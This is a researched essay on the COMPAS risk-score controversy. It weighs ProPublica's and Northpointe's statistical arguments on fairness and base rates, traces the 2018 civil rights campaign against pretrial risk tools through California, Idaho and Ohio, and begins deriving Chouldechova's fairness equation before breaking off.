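Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan attributed the large difference in false positive rates to different base rates of recidivism. The base rate in the data was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so Black defendants tended to have higher scores. They called the pattern "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica*, the web page that introduces the report, gives as its first finding that ProPublica relied on statistics that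 did not account for the different base rates.

Flores and two colleagues, who defended COMPAS in *Federal Probation*, published counts for 5,278 Black and white defendants in Broward County. Across both races, 32% of people with Low scores, 55% of those with Medium scores and 75% of those with High scores were arrested again. If these percentages had held exactly for each race, a rating would have meant the same thing for Black and white defendants. With each group's actual mix of Low, Medium and High scores, the false positive rates would then have been about 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. The actual rates in that sample were 42% and 22%.

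So the whole gap in false positive rates comes from how the two groups' scores are distributed. A group with more people above the cutoff will also have more people above it who are never arrested again. This strongly supports Northpointe, because the gap cannot by itself show that COMPAS exaggerates the risk of Black defendants.

To the argument that one would expect more Black defendants in the higher-risk group, ProPublica replied, "That is true, but not the whole story." Its remaining concern was for defendants who are labeled higher risk but do not reoffend. In the philosophy paper *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) sides with the company on the measure, arguing against equal false positive rates as a test of fairness. The base-rate argument also depends on rearrest being a fair record of who reoffends, which is a separate question.

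The company's researchers did not explain the argument very clearly. They wrote that model errors do not take the base rate into account, but also, in the same report, that false positive rates rise as the base rate rises. Both statements can be true, although Hamilton treats them as contradictory. The formula for the false positive rate has no term for the base rate, since the rate is calculated only among people without a new arrest. But a group with more high-risk members usually has more people just above the cutoff, and some of them will have no new arrest.

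Northpointe's researchers also used the base rate to defend the violent scale. ProPublica had reported that only 20% of the people rated higher risk for violence were arrested for it, and the researchers answered that this was about twice the base rate of 11%. That is a fair reply to the suggestion that the scale is worthless, but a label that is wrong four times in five is still a weak reason to hold someone. About 92% of the people rated low had no arrest for violence, only slightly more than the 89% of all defendants who had none.

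### The technical charges

The company's report also accused ProPublica of several errors in method, and ProPublica answered each accusation in a technical response. Some of the accusations carry much more weight than others.

One of Northpointe's objections was that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rate by combining Medium and High scores. ProPublica answered that Northpointe itself treats the two alike, writing in its manual that both "garner more interest from supervision agencies" than low scores do. It also pointed to its earlier test using High scores alone. Northpointe was right that including Medium scores raises the rates, but the gap between Black and white defendants remains when only High scores are counted, though it shrinks from 21 percentage points to 11.

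Flores and colleagues made the same objection, but their own tables still show a gap at the higher cutoff, with false positive rates of 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. They call this a "somewhat different pattern", which is accurate about the size of the rates but misleading about the racial gap. They acknowledge that the higher cutoff also misses 62% of the Black defendants and 80% of the white defendants who had a new arrest. ProPublica has the stronger argument on this point, since the gap also appears when no cutoff is used. Hamilton calculated the average decile score of people who had no new arrest and got 4.22 for Black defendants and 2.94 for white defendants.

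Northpointe had a stronger case against the regression behind ProPublica's "45 percent more likely" figure. Researchers usually test for bias by predicting new arrests from the score, race and the combination of the two. ProPublica instead predicted the score from race, age, record and whether the person was later arrested. Northpointe called this a misspecified "reverse" regression. Flores and colleagues thought the reporters had confused their independent and dependent variables.

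ProPublica fairly replied that it only wanted to know whether race went with a higher score, which its model does test. Northpointe also accused ProPublica of miscalculating the percentages, but the 45% figure is correct for the model's reference person. The result proves less than the reporters thought, because two people with the same outcome, age band and number of prior offences can still have had different chances of a new arrest. If one group has a higher average risk for reasons that the model omits, an accurate tool will give its members higher scores, and race will appear to matter. The race coefficient largely measures the same thing as the false positive gap, with some adjustments for age and record.

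ProPublica also offered the regression as proof that it had taken base rates into account. This was a mistake, because the regression compares people with the same outcome, which a false positive rate already does. Northpointe was right in substance that ProPublica had not accounted for base rates.

Northpointe printed nearly identical ROC curves for Black and white defendants. An ROC curve plots the share of rearrested people whom a tool flags against its false positive rate, at every cutoff, and the AUC is the area under it. ProPublica objected that Northpointe had smoothed the curves. Smoothing suits a measure that varies continuously, but COMPAS deciles are whole numbers from 1 to 10, and ProPublica's unsmoothed curves showed visible differences between the races.

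The objection to the smoothing is fair but hardly matters, because two groups can share one curve and still have very different error rates. At the cutoff of 5, COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, with a false positive rate of 45%, and 52% of the white defendants who had one, with a false positive rate of 23%. These points are far apart on what may be almost the same curve. Northpointe also complained that ProPublica should have called its comparison at this cutoff inconclusive, presumably because the tool did better for one race on one rate and worse on the other. ProPublica answered that the comparison would add no insight, which does not address that complaint.

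Northpointe was right that some time intervals in ProPublica's survival analysis overlapped, but the error was trivial. The analysis divided each person's record into periods out of custody, which should not overlap. ProPublica checked and found overlaps for four of the 10,985 people in the violent-scale data. It said it regretted the error and that leaving them out would not change the results.

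A last objection was that ProPublica had not checked whether the software used the same norm group for everybody. Deciles depend on this reference group. The reporters answered that they had used the Low, Medium and High labels each defendant received. That is enough for a study of how the ratings worked in practice, since judges saw the same labels, but not for a study of the formula itself.

### Mistakes in ProPublica's replies

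In answering Northpointe, ProPublica twice blurred the distinction between the two kinds of error. In its technical response, for example, it inferred that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. It based this on the likelihood ratios, which give only the factor by which the rating raises a person's odds of reoffending. A white defendant's odds rise by more (0.65 × 2.23 = 1.45), but a Black defendant's start higher and end higher (1.06 × 1.61 = 1.70). The inference would hold only if the two groups' base rates were equal or close to it, and Northpointe's main argument was that they differ.

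The other mistake is in the reply for general readers, where ProPublica presented the false positive rates as shares of the defendants rated higher risk. In the same reply, it described the 1,488 white defendants who had no new arrest as "categorized as higher risk", although COMPAS had put only 349 of them in that category. A reader who took the reply literally would conclude that a higher-risk rating was right for 77% of white defendants and 55% of Black defendants, and that predictive parity had failed badly.

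ProPublica also countered that Northpointe had compared the races without adjusting for age, sex and prior crimes. When its reporters made those adjustments, they found that high-scoring Black defendants were *less* risky than comparable white defendants. Both companies' figures could be correct, because Black defendants with High scores may be arrested slightly more often overall, but less often than white defendants with the same score and record. A judge who has both the score and the record would want to know that. Still, this claim is narrower than the original article's, and the regressions by Flores and colleagues do not support it, though they adjust only for age and sex.

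Neither side had said precisely what it meant by bias. In August 2016 a data scientist posting as abegong (2016) raised this in an online exchange with Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica reporters. Larson first corrected a mistake by abegong, who had compared scores for violence with arrests for any crime. With the right scores, the rearrest rates of Black and white defendants at each decile were closer together. Abegong then asked whether ProPublica was claiming that COMPAS was statistically biased, meaning that its predictions were systematically off for one race, or that it was unfair in some other way. Larson replied that abegong should take a closer look at the published articles. An answer would have made ProPublica's case clearer, because its best evidence supports the second claim and offers little support for the first.

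### The test from psychology

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp applied a standard from psychological testing, where psychologists have long had to decide whether an aptitude test is biased against a group of applicants. The professional bodies for psychology and educational research publish joint standards for doing so. Under these, bias depends on whether the same score predicts the same outcome in each group, and a difference in average scores does not prove it. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) also describes the standards as widely accepted, but warns that a mistaken high-risk label can harm a defendant directly.

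None of the three worked for Northpointe, and they wrote that they were neither advocating COMPAS nor endorsing risk scores at sentencing. But they favoured risk assessment elsewhere in the correctional system and feared that ProPublica's article would stall efforts to reduce imprisonment. Anthony Flores taught at California State University, Bakersfield. Kristin Bechtel worked at the Crime and Justice Institute, which promoted the paper by stating that 30 years of research had shown that risk assessment can be done without racial bias. Christopher Lowenkamp worked for the administrative office of the federal courts, which have their own risk tool, and had co-written a study concluding that the tool was not racially biased. Northpointe linked to the paper from its web page as a refutation of ProPublica.

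They used ProPublica's files and kept only Black and white defendants, which left 5,278 people for the general scale and 3,967 for the violent one. These are the shares with a new arrest at each level:

| Level | General: Black | General: white | Violent: Black | Violent: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% | 13% | 9% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% | 27% | 22% |
| High | 75% | 73% | 47% | 38% |

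The AUCs were again close, at 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants on the general scale, and 0.70 and 0.68 on the violent scale.

The formal test is a series of regressions that predict a new arrest. In the first, which uses only age, sex and race, a Black defendant's odds of a new arrest for any crime are 1.45 times those of a white defendant of the same age and sex. The next regressions add the decile score. If the score means the same for both races, race should add nothing to the prediction once the score is included. If race still has an effect, the groups differ in *intercept*, meaning that one has more arrests than the other at every score. The last regression lets the effect of the score differ by race, which tests for a difference in *slope*, where each extra decile adds more risk for one group than for the other.

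On the general scale, Flores and colleagues found that the odds ratio for race fell from 1.45 to 1.09 once they added the score to the model, and was no longer statistically significant. The slopes for Black and white defendants were almost identical. They concluded that a given COMPAS score means roughly the same likelihood of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race.

Hamilton ran the test on the same number of people but left out age and sex. The odds ratio for race was then 1.14 and only just significant, though the slopes still matched. By the psychologists' standard, that counts as bias in the intercept, but the bias is small. At a score of 5, Hamilton's coefficients give a white defendant about a 48% chance of a new arrest and a Black defendant about 51%. The bias favours Black defendants, because the score understates their chance of rearrest relative to white defendants. Hamilton's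 test is the right one for an official who looks only at the score, while the test that includes age and sex is right for an official who also considers them.

The violent scale fits the conclusion less well. In the High group, 47% of Black defendants and 38% of white defendants were arrested for a violent offence. Flores and colleagues say that such differences are no sign of bias in the tool. But by their own standard, a given score should correspond to the same arrest rate for each race, and rates nine points apart are hard to call the same. They report that race had no significant effect once the score was in the model. Yet race's odds ratio was still 1.24, and by the fit statistics they print, adding race improves the model at the usual 0.05 threshold (p is about 0.02). On this scale, the claim that a given score means the same for both races is at best approximately true. The error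 is in the same direction as before, with Black defendants arrested more often than white defendants with the same rating.

Flores and colleagues were also right to object when ProPublica cited an interaction with a p-value of 0.0578 as evidence that COMPAS worked differently by race. The result missed the usual threshold of 0.05, and Flores and colleagues argued that 0.001 would have been more suitable, because even trivial differences can reach the usual threshold in a sample of more than 10,000 people.

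Flores and colleagues' objection to the sample is less convincing. They wrote that the two recidivism scales were built for people under supervision after their cases had been decided, such as probationers. COMPAS has a separate scale for pretrial failure. ProPublica had removed the probation and parole cases and studied only people awaiting trial, and Flores and colleagues considered this enough by itself to discredit the study.

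But Broward County did give these scores to people awaiting trial, and ProPublica chose those cases because pretrial release was the county's main use of the scores. If the scales should not be used before trial, the complaint is mainly against the county. The objection also undercuts the rejoinder's own finding that COMPAS is free of bias, because that finding comes from tests on the same people.

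"False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses" acknowledges some limits. It did not redo ProPublica's survival analysis, it counted only new arrests as the outcome, and its result may not hold in other places or for other tools. ProPublica responded with a marked-up copy of the paper, which a Harvard-hosted course book lists under Angwin's name as *Pro Publica comments on "False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses"*.

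### An error in the data that both sides used

None of these authors noticed that ProPublica's two-year file contained too many people with new arrests. Barenstein, a Federal Trade Commission economist working independently of the agency, found the error three years later by plotting the dates defendants were scored (*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, 2019).

ProPublica's records ended on 1 April 2016, so a two-year follow-up was possible only for people scored by 1 April 2014. The reporters correctly dropped people scored later who had no new arrest, but kept those who had one. That added 998 people, all of them rearrested, to a file that should have had 6,216. Without them, the rearrest rate for the whole file falls from 45% to 36%.

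| | Black: original | Black: corrected | White: original | White: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Rated higher risk, no new arrest | 37% | 45% | 41% | 51% |
| Rated low, new arrest | 35% | 27% | 29% | 22% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |

The false positive rates do not change, because they are based only on people without a new arrest, and the error did not affect that group. The false negative rates barely change, because the extra people had about the same mix of scores as the others who were rearrested. ProPublica's error therefore does not change its main finding.

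Northpointe's figures depend on the base rate, so they change a good deal on the corrected data. A higher-risk rating was wrong for about half of the white defendants who received it and 45% of the Black defendants. The gap between the races widens from four points to six for higher-risk ratings and narrows from six points to five for low ratings, so predictive parity holds about as well as before. Higher-risk ratings were less reliable than either side had reported, and low ratings were more reliable. The share of all defendants whom COMPAS classified correctly hardly changes, at about 66%.

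## The civil rights groups' case against risk scores, and what lawmakers did

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which statistics show whether a risk score is fair. On 30 July 2018, more than 100 organisations argued that courts should not use such scores to decide who waits for trial in jail, even if the statistics are sound.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an alliance of national civil rights groups, led the effort against risk scores. Its web page *Pretrial Risk Assessments* lists 119 signers, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the NAACP, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and about twenty local bail funds, which pay bail for people who cannot afford it.

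### What the signers asked for

The signers also opposed money bail, which keeps defendants in jail if they cannot pay. By 2018 many officials who wanted to end money bail planned to replace it with risk scores. The signers wanted neither, and called for the release of most accused people, with detention as a last resort after a prompt hearing. At that hearing the prosecution would have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, a substantial risk of flight or a specific danger to particular people.

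They also expected some places to keep using scores, and set six conditions for doing so:

- The tool must help to reduce racial disparities.
- Local residents, including people who have been in jail, must have a say in its design, and independent data scientists must retest it regularly.
- The tool may recommend release but never detention. Anyone it does not recommend for release gets a hearing.
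- No court may impose detention or supervision without an individual hearing at which the defence can contest the case.
- The tool must report a person's chance of success after release, and predict only what happens while the case is open.
- The public and the defence must be able to inspect how the tool works, and defence lawyers must be able to challenge their client's score.

In the longer text, the signers made stricter demands. They wanted officials to withdraw any tool that did not lead to a measurable, independently audited fall in the number of people detained, until someone had recalibrated it to do so. They also wanted designers to give far more weight to avoiding false positives than false negatives, because the signers thought it much worse to jail the wrong person than to release the wrong person.

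The six conditions and the coalition's press release, *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*, address pretrial tools in general and don't name COMPAS. But Broward County used COMPAS for pretrial release, which would have broken at least three of the conditions. Northpointe keeps the weights secret, its recidivism scales predict arrests over two years whether or not the case is still open, and the results label people Low, Medium or High risk instead of giving their chance of success.

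The signers took no formal side in the statistical dispute. They mentioned error-rate balance and predictive parity as possible measures of fairness and left the choice to each jurisdiction, with advice from residents and independent experts. But they fairly clearly preferred a view close to ProPublica's, since they wanted no racial group to bear an undue burden from a tool's mistakes and cared most about false positives.

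### Why good statistics would not settle it

David Robinson and Logan Koepke of Upturn, a Washington group that works on technology and civil rights, set out the argument in *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019), a brief commissioned by the MacArthur Foundation. They accept that several widely used tools are well calibrated, so that a given score means about the same chance of success for Black and white defendants, but they deny that this makes a tool neutral. A calibrated tool can still label as high risk a larger share of Black than white defendants who would have succeeded, as COMPAS did in Broward. They also argue that police treat Black and white people differently, so the same arrest record does not mean the same thing for both.

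In their comments on *Proposed California Rules of Court 4.10 and 4.40* (2018), Upturn, the Leadership Conference and five other groups raised a legal objection that would remain even if better data fixed both problems. Under the California law then in question, a judge could detain someone only if no nonmonetary condition of release would reasonably protect the public and bring the person back to court. The groups argued that a score estimates the risk before anyone has offered help or supervision. A defendant who is likely to miss a court date without a reminder may be unlikely to miss it with one, and only the risk with a reminder is relevant to detention.

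The Brooklyn Community Bail Fund, one of the signers, reported that New York City's tool had rated 88% of the fund's clients a moderate or high risk of flight, yet 95% of its clients attended every court date. This is a poor test of the tool because the clients had the fund's help. In Route Fifty's *Pretrial Risk Assessments Come Under Fire From Civil Rights Groups* (2018), Rachel Foran, the fund's managing director, attributed the high attendance to phone reminders. Still, a rating that doesn't account for such help could mislead a judge.

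The legal objection is a strong argument against using a score to justify detention, but it gives little reason to stop using one to speed up release. In California, the groups conceded that a score might help a court identify people it should release immediately. On its own, the objection supports the conditions in the 2018 statement better than it supports the call to stop using the tools.

The signers based that call more on how scores affect the politics of reform. They feared that a computer-generated score would make an unfair system look impartial. Robinson and Koepke add that officials might spend their money and effort on installing a tool instead of making changes that would free more people.

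They also object to the labels. They regard deciding how much risk counts as "high" as a moral and political choice, which designers often make out of public view. In the highest risk group, 83.5% of people succeed on pretrial release under the federal tool, 74% under the Public Safety Assessment, a rival to COMPAS, and 57.9% under COMPAS. A judge who sees "high risk" may well expect worse. In the Broward data, by contrast, about three quarters of the people with High scores had a new arrest, but that was over two years. How alarming a label is depends heavily on the length of time it covers, which supports the signers' demand that tools predict only what happens while the case is open.

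A group of 27 researchers from MIT, Harvard, Princeton and other universities came to a similar conclusion in July 2019. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (2019), they argued that no available tool could adequately distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's. They recommended other reforms because they did not think technical fixes would solve the problems.

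All these critics face the difficulty that a judge without a score still sees the same arrests in the defendant's criminal record. Insha Rahman of the Vera Institute of Justice, a reform group that had built one of the first pretrial tools in the 1960s, made this point in The Appeal's *Criminal Justice Group Drops Support For Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*. Rahman said a place can reject the tools and "still have tremendous racial disparities" because judges have so much discretion. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which developed the Public Safety Assessment, answered the 2018 statement by saying that its tool only gives judges information, which they can ignore. Based on early research, the foundation believed the tool could reduce both detention and racial disparities.

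Robinson and Koepke think nobody can yet say in general whether the tools reduce jailing or worsen disparities, because places that adopt a tool usually change other things at the same time. They see the disagreement as largely about the burden of proof. The foundation was willing to use scores while research continued, but the signers wanted to end the use of any tool that had not been shown to produce results.

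### Reformers who had supported the scores

Many people who disagreed with the statement, like its signers, wanted fewer people in jail before trial. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a Baltimore nonprofit, had spent years promoting scores as a replacement for money bail. It helped persuade New Jersey to adopt them in 2014 and helped them spread to most states, according to Simonite's *Algorithms Were Supposed to Fix the Bail System. They Haven't* (2020). The Arnold and MacArthur foundations, which were both funding work on pretrial reform, did not sign the statement.

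Demand for such tools continued after ProPublica's article. An Arnold Foundation spokesman told *Government Technology* that the foundation received roughly 100 inquiries about the Public Safety Assessment in 2015, 200 in 2016 and 250 in 2017. *Government Technology* also reported that COMPAS was used in 35 states and the Public Safety Assessment in 18.

But Rahman told The Appeal that Vera "really started to sound the alarm" about risk tools after ProPublica's 2016 report. This is unusually direct evidence that the Broward findings changed an organisation's position on pretrial tools in general, though the interview took place almost four years later.

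Public defenders were slower to oppose risk scores. In May 2017 five national organisations of defence lawyers, including the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and the National Association for Public Defense, issued a *Joint Statement in Support of the Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. They strongly endorsed validated tools "in all jurisdictions" and wrote that concerns about racial bias should not deter anyone from using them.

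A year after ProPublica's article, five leading organisations of defence lawyers cited release rates of 90% in Washington, DC, and New Jersey as part of their evidence. As proof that a tool did not discriminate, they also cited the Arnold Foundation's finding that Black and white defendants at each risk level in Kentucky failed at "virtually indistinguishable rates". Northpointe had used the same kind of evidence to defend COMPAS.

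The lawyers' updated *Joint Statement* (March 2019) limited its earlier endorsement to places where local defence lawyers and affected communities had reason to think a tool would reduce unnecessary detention and racial bias. It dropped the Kentucky finding, the success stories and the sentence telling readers not to let concerns about bias deter them. It added that courts should use scores only to find the least restrictive conditions of release, "not to justify detention".

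A footnote attributes the change to "many thoughtful concerns" that had arisen since 2017, but names no critics. It also says that some defenders thought they could win fairer reforms without the tools. The new conditions closely resemble those in the 2018 statement, which the Defender Association of Philadelphia and Brooklyn Defender Services had signed, so the coalition probably had some influence. But the five organisations did not join the coalition's call to stop using the tools, and they still thought that scores had helped some places replace money bail.

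The Pretrial Justice Institute went further on 7 February 2020, announcing in its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* that the tools could "no longer be a part of our solution" because the data behind them reflected structural racism. It said it had always opposed using scores to decide on detention, but it now also opposed using them to set conditions of release, such as curfews and electronic monitoring. It had also stopped promoting the tools as a way to reform bail, which was the larger change because the institute had helped to spread them so widely.

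The link to the advocacy is well documented in this case. The institute wrote that about three years earlier it had "heard but did not fully appreciate" the opposition of civil rights organisations, people affected by the system and researchers. Its executive partner, Meghan Guevara, told The Appeal that the change had taken two years and came after work with civil rights advocates. Disappointing results also contributed. Some places that followed the institute's advice had released many more people, but many had not, and racial disparities persisted in both groups.

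Some experts still defended the tools after several prominent organisations had reversed their positions. One was the psychologist Sarah Desmarais, who had told ProPublica in 2016 about the lack of research on bias. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2022) addressed the fear that the tools increase detention and racial disparities. Desmarais and John Monahan knew the opposing case well, because both had belonged to the MacArthur project whose members reviewed drafts of Robinson and Koepke's brief. The association of pretrial services agencies, whose members' work involves these tools, reports in *Pretrial Assessments* (NAPSA, 2024) that most studies found no bias or disparities in them. Robinson and Koepke had already accepted much of that evidence, at least on calibration, but rejected the conclusion.

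### California's SB 10 and the 2020 referendum

A California bill to end money bail tested the alliance between opponents of money bail and opponents of risk scores. State Senator Robert Hertzberg introduced the bill, Senate Bill 10, in December 2016. Its co-sponsors were the ACLU of California, the Ella Baker Center for Human Rights and Silicon Valley De-Bug, a community organisation in San Jose.

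The version of SB 10 before the legislature in the summer of 2018 would have let local governments use risk tools but required a tool to be "equally accurate across all racial groups, ethnic groups and genders". Officials would also have had to test it for bias and adjust it to minimise unequal results. When the national ACLU signed the coalition's statement that July, Natasha Minsker of the ACLU of California told *Government Technology* that SB 10 was consistent with it. She had a point, because the statement set conditions for places that kept using the tools, and the bill met some of them. But the statement's first advice was not to use the tools at all, which fit awkwardly with supporting a bill that allowed them.

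In August Hertzberg unveiled amendments that gave judges more discretion to jail people before trial, and many advocates turned against the bill, according to SPUR (2020), a California policy group. The ACLU of California announced that it now opposed SB 10, saying the bill could not guarantee a substantial reduction in pretrial detention or provide sufficient due process. Silicon Valley De-Bug called the new version a "legislative bait and switch" in its *Letter of Opposition to California's False Bail Reform Bill* and warned that it might keep more people in jail than the existing system.

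Concern about risk tools also helped lead Equal Justice Under Law and other groups to withdraw their support, according to Bolts' *California Could End Cash Bail. But is This Alternative Any Better?* The ACLU of California's timing and stated reasons, though, suggest that the amendments influenced its decision more than the national statement, which it had considered compatible with the bill only weeks earlier.

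Governor Jerry Brown signed SB 10 on 28 August 2018. The ACLU of California complained in its response, *Governor Brown Signs Bail Reform Legislation Opposed by ACLU* (2018), that the law did not do enough about racial bias, and asked Hertzberg to keep his promise of new legislation to address bias in risk tools.

The coalition then sought court rules that would provide the protections it had failed to win in the legislature. Upturn and its partners told California's Judicial Council, which was drafting the rules, that earlier versions of SB 10 had contained safeguards missing from the law. These included equal accuracy across races, tests for biased predictions, and a distinction between people who deliberately avoid court and people who miss a date for other reasons. The draft rules required courts to give the score "significant weight" without defining the term. The groups asked the council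 to stop courts from using a score to decide whether to release someone at all, and to approve no tool whose maker claimed trade secrecy, which would have excluded COMPAS as long as its weights were secret.

These comments are good evidence of what the advocates wanted, but they had little chance to affect anyone's case under SB 10, because the law never took effect. The bail industry collected enough signatures to force a statewide vote on it, held in November 2020 as Proposition 25. A yes vote was a vote to keep the law.

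The reformers split again over the ballot measure. The ACLU of Southern California opposed it, objecting to risk tools that were "racially and socioeconomically biased" (Los Angeles Times, *California voters to decide whether to end cash bail system*, 2020). Human Rights Watch (2020) also urged a no vote and opposed any use of the tools. The ACLU of Northern California stayed neutral because it thought SB 10 deeply flawed but feared that repeal would make it much harder to pass a better law against commercial bail. The ballot record *Referendum on Law That Replaced Money Bail* (2020) shows that Californians for Safety and Justice, a reform group, signed the official argument in favour, and the president of the state's NAACP signed the argument against.

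Some of the racial disparity that critics expected would have arisen even with a perfectly fair risk score, because SB 10 required jails to hold everyone booked for a felony until they were assessed. The Public Policy Institute of California's *Pretrial Reform in California* projected that, under this rule, African Americans would be 12 percentage points more likely than other people to be held for an assessment.

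Voters rejected Proposition 25, and California kept money bail, but the civil rights groups can claim only part of the credit. The bail industry had put the question on the ballot and paid for most of the opposition. By 14 October 2020 the no side had raised $10.2 million, of which $9.8 million went to a committee sponsored by the American Bail Association, according to the California Secretary of State (2020). The main committee on the yes side had raised more, $13.4 million, so the industry did not win simply by outspending its opponents. KTVU's *California retains cash bail, rejects punishment rollbacks* (2020) attributed the defeat to "an unusual coalition of opponents on both the left and right". Objections to risk scores may have persuaded some liberal voters, but no one can tell from the result how many.

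Hertzberg, in the North Coast Journal, blamed the industry's millions and a "new batch of doubters" who had not lived through the compromises of 2017 and 2018. But the bill's co-sponsors had turned against it in August 2018, which is hard to reconcile with his account.

The repeal removed SB 10's requirement that counties use a validated risk assessment, but still allowed them to use one. San Francisco, Santa Cruz County and Tulare County had already adopted the Public Safety Assessment by 2018. The vote was therefore a limited victory for the groups that opposed both money bail and risk scores. A court ruling in August 2020 helped them more. California Policy Lab's *Proposition 25's Predicted Impact in San Francisco and Sonoma Counties* explains that the state's Supreme Court upheld the part of an earlier decision that requires judges to consider what a defendant can afford when they set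 bail.

### Idaho's law against secret pretrial tools

The bail industry used the civil rights case for its own ends. *Studying the Risk Assessment Tool* (2020), a post on a bail trade blog, promoted a pamphlet that cited the 100 civil rights groups as a reason to reject risk assessment. Jeff Clayton, head of the American Bail Coalition, cited ProPublica's findings on COMPAS in JURIST's *The Black Box of Bail Algorithms* (2019) while praising an Idaho bill, the clearest case of a law that drew on the 2018 statement.

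Greg Chaney, a Republican in the Idaho House of Representatives, and Cherie Buckner-Webb, a Democratic senator, introduced the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) in February of that year. The original version barred any pretrial algorithm that had not first been shown to be "free of bias". To meet that definition, a tool had to predict successfully at the same rate for people in legally protected classes as for everyone else, and its error rate had to be balanced between the two groups.

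The wording is loose, but it seems to require tools to pass both Northpointe's test and ProPublica's. On the Broward figures, COMPAS would have come close to passing Northpointe's test and would clearly have failed ProPublica's. When groups have different base rates, few if any real tools could pass both.

The people who used the tools in Idaho apparently saw this. In *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*, Chaney (2019) wrote that the strongest resistance came once it emerged that nobody could show the tools to be free of bias, which meant the bill would have eliminated them. Chaney did not want that, and the House settled for requiring transparency. But in MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, Chaney said that if removing bias was too great a restriction on the tools, "then maybe that's what needs to happen". The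 two accounts agree on why the bias test was dropped but leave Chaney's own preference unclear.

The Idaho Legislature passed a shorter bill. It lets anyone inspect the data and documents that a builder used to make or validate a pretrial tool. If the court considered such a tool in a case, the parties may see all the calculations and data behind the defendant's score. No builder or user may claim trade secrecy to withhold those materials in a civil or criminal case. The Senate approved the bill 33 to 0 and the House approved the final version 60 to 0, according to LegiScan's *ID H0118* (2019). Governor Brad Little signed it on 28 March 2019, and it took effect on 1 July. The Electronic Privacy Information Center called it the first state law of its kind in *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019).

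Chaney said the bill drew on sources including the Leadership Conference's principles and a law review article by Rebecca Wexler about companies that use trade secrecy to withhold evidence from defendants. The bill's right to see the calculation behind one's own score is very close to the coalition's sixth condition. Chaney told MuckRock that news reports about possible bias had prompted the interest, and cited ProPublica's study of COMPAS among the grounds for the bill in an opinion article, *Predictive Algorithms in the Justice System Must Have Aggressive Oversight*.

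Local politics probably did as much to get the bill passed. The year before, a movement that included the Idaho Supreme Court had proposed removing the right to bail from the state constitution and detaining people on the basis of risk. Chaney wanted rules for the algorithms before that proposal came back. By Chaney's account, the only organised opposition came from Idaho's criminal defence lawyers, who pointed to an agreement to introduce a package in 2020 that would expand risk assessment. This made legislators keener on the bill. The ACLU of Idaho supported it with amendments, and the bail industry praised it. The philanthropist John Arnold endorsed it for Arnold Ventures, the foundation's successor, although Chaney had expected a fight. Arnold accepted that private companies might leave the market if they could not protect their formulas, and thought that charities should build open tools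 instead.

The Idaho law applies only to tools that inform bail or conditions of release before trial, although MuckRock described it as covering parole decisions. It would not help a defendant whose sentencing involved COMPAS, as in the Loomis case in Wisconsin. It gives researchers and defence lawyers the means to look for bias, but it does not require anyone to test a tool for racial bias, which was the bill's original purpose. The law was still in the Idaho Code in 2026.

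### Ohio, and a return to the argument over money

In Ohio the advocates won a smaller change. The state Supreme Court's draft of new bail rules gave judges "the option of considering the results of a validated risk assessment tool", according to Court News Ohio. In November 2019 the state's ACLU sent the court a *Comment on Proposed Amendments to Criminal Rule 46*, asking for revisions. The justices voted 5 to 2 to remove the language on risk tools and sent the rules to the legislature on 15 January 2020.

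The Appeal, citing a Cleveland news site, reported that the ACLU of Ohio had persuaded the justices. The order of events fits that account, but it is a secondhand report of their reasons. The Appeal also wrote that the language would have required the state to provide every judge with a tool, whereas the court's own notice described an option. Removing the language did not ban the tools. Chief Justice Maureen O'Connor, who voted to keep it, said that judges used risk assessments every day and would continue to. She attributed the alleged bias to minority defendants having more past convictions, a statistic she called "real". The ACLU of Ohio argued that using criminal history made the tools unfair.

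More recent campaigns have returned to money bail itself. Illinois has abolished it. The state's law relies mainly on categories of charge and makes limited use of risk assessments, which is closer to what the 2018 signers wanted than anything California passed. The U.S. House, however, has passed two bills, H.R. 5625 and H.R. 6260, that are opposed by the Bail Project, a charity that pays bail for people who cannot afford it. The charity says the bills would push states to rely more on money bail and expose groups like itself to criminal liability.

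## Why the two fairness tests conflict, and which should govern

Idaho's original bill seemed to require something impossible, since no realistic tool can pass both Northpointe's test and ProPublica's when two groups have different base rates. By January 2017, three groups of researchers had proved versions of this result, and all three cited the argument over COMPAS. Lawyers and philosophers still disagree on the separate question of which test a court should put first.

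### One equation for both tests

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova gave the simplest version in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Her equation links the false positive rate (FPR) to the base rate (p), the positive predictive value (PPV) and the false negative rate (FNR). The paper states the equation without deriving it, but the derivation takes only a few steps from a four-cell table.

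| | New arrest | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | A | B |
| Low risk | C | D |

- Out of N people, pN have a new arrest and (1 − p)N do not.
- The tool flags a share 1 − FNR of the people with a new arrest, so A = (1 − FNR) × pN.
- A share PPV of all the flags are right, so each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. That gives B = A × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
- The false positive rate is B divided by everyone without a new arrest, which is B ÷ (1 − p)N.

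Putting these together, N cancels out and leaves:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

ProPublica's Broward counts fit the equation, as they must:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 1,901 ÷ 1,795 = 1.059 | 966 ÷ 1,488 = 0.649 |
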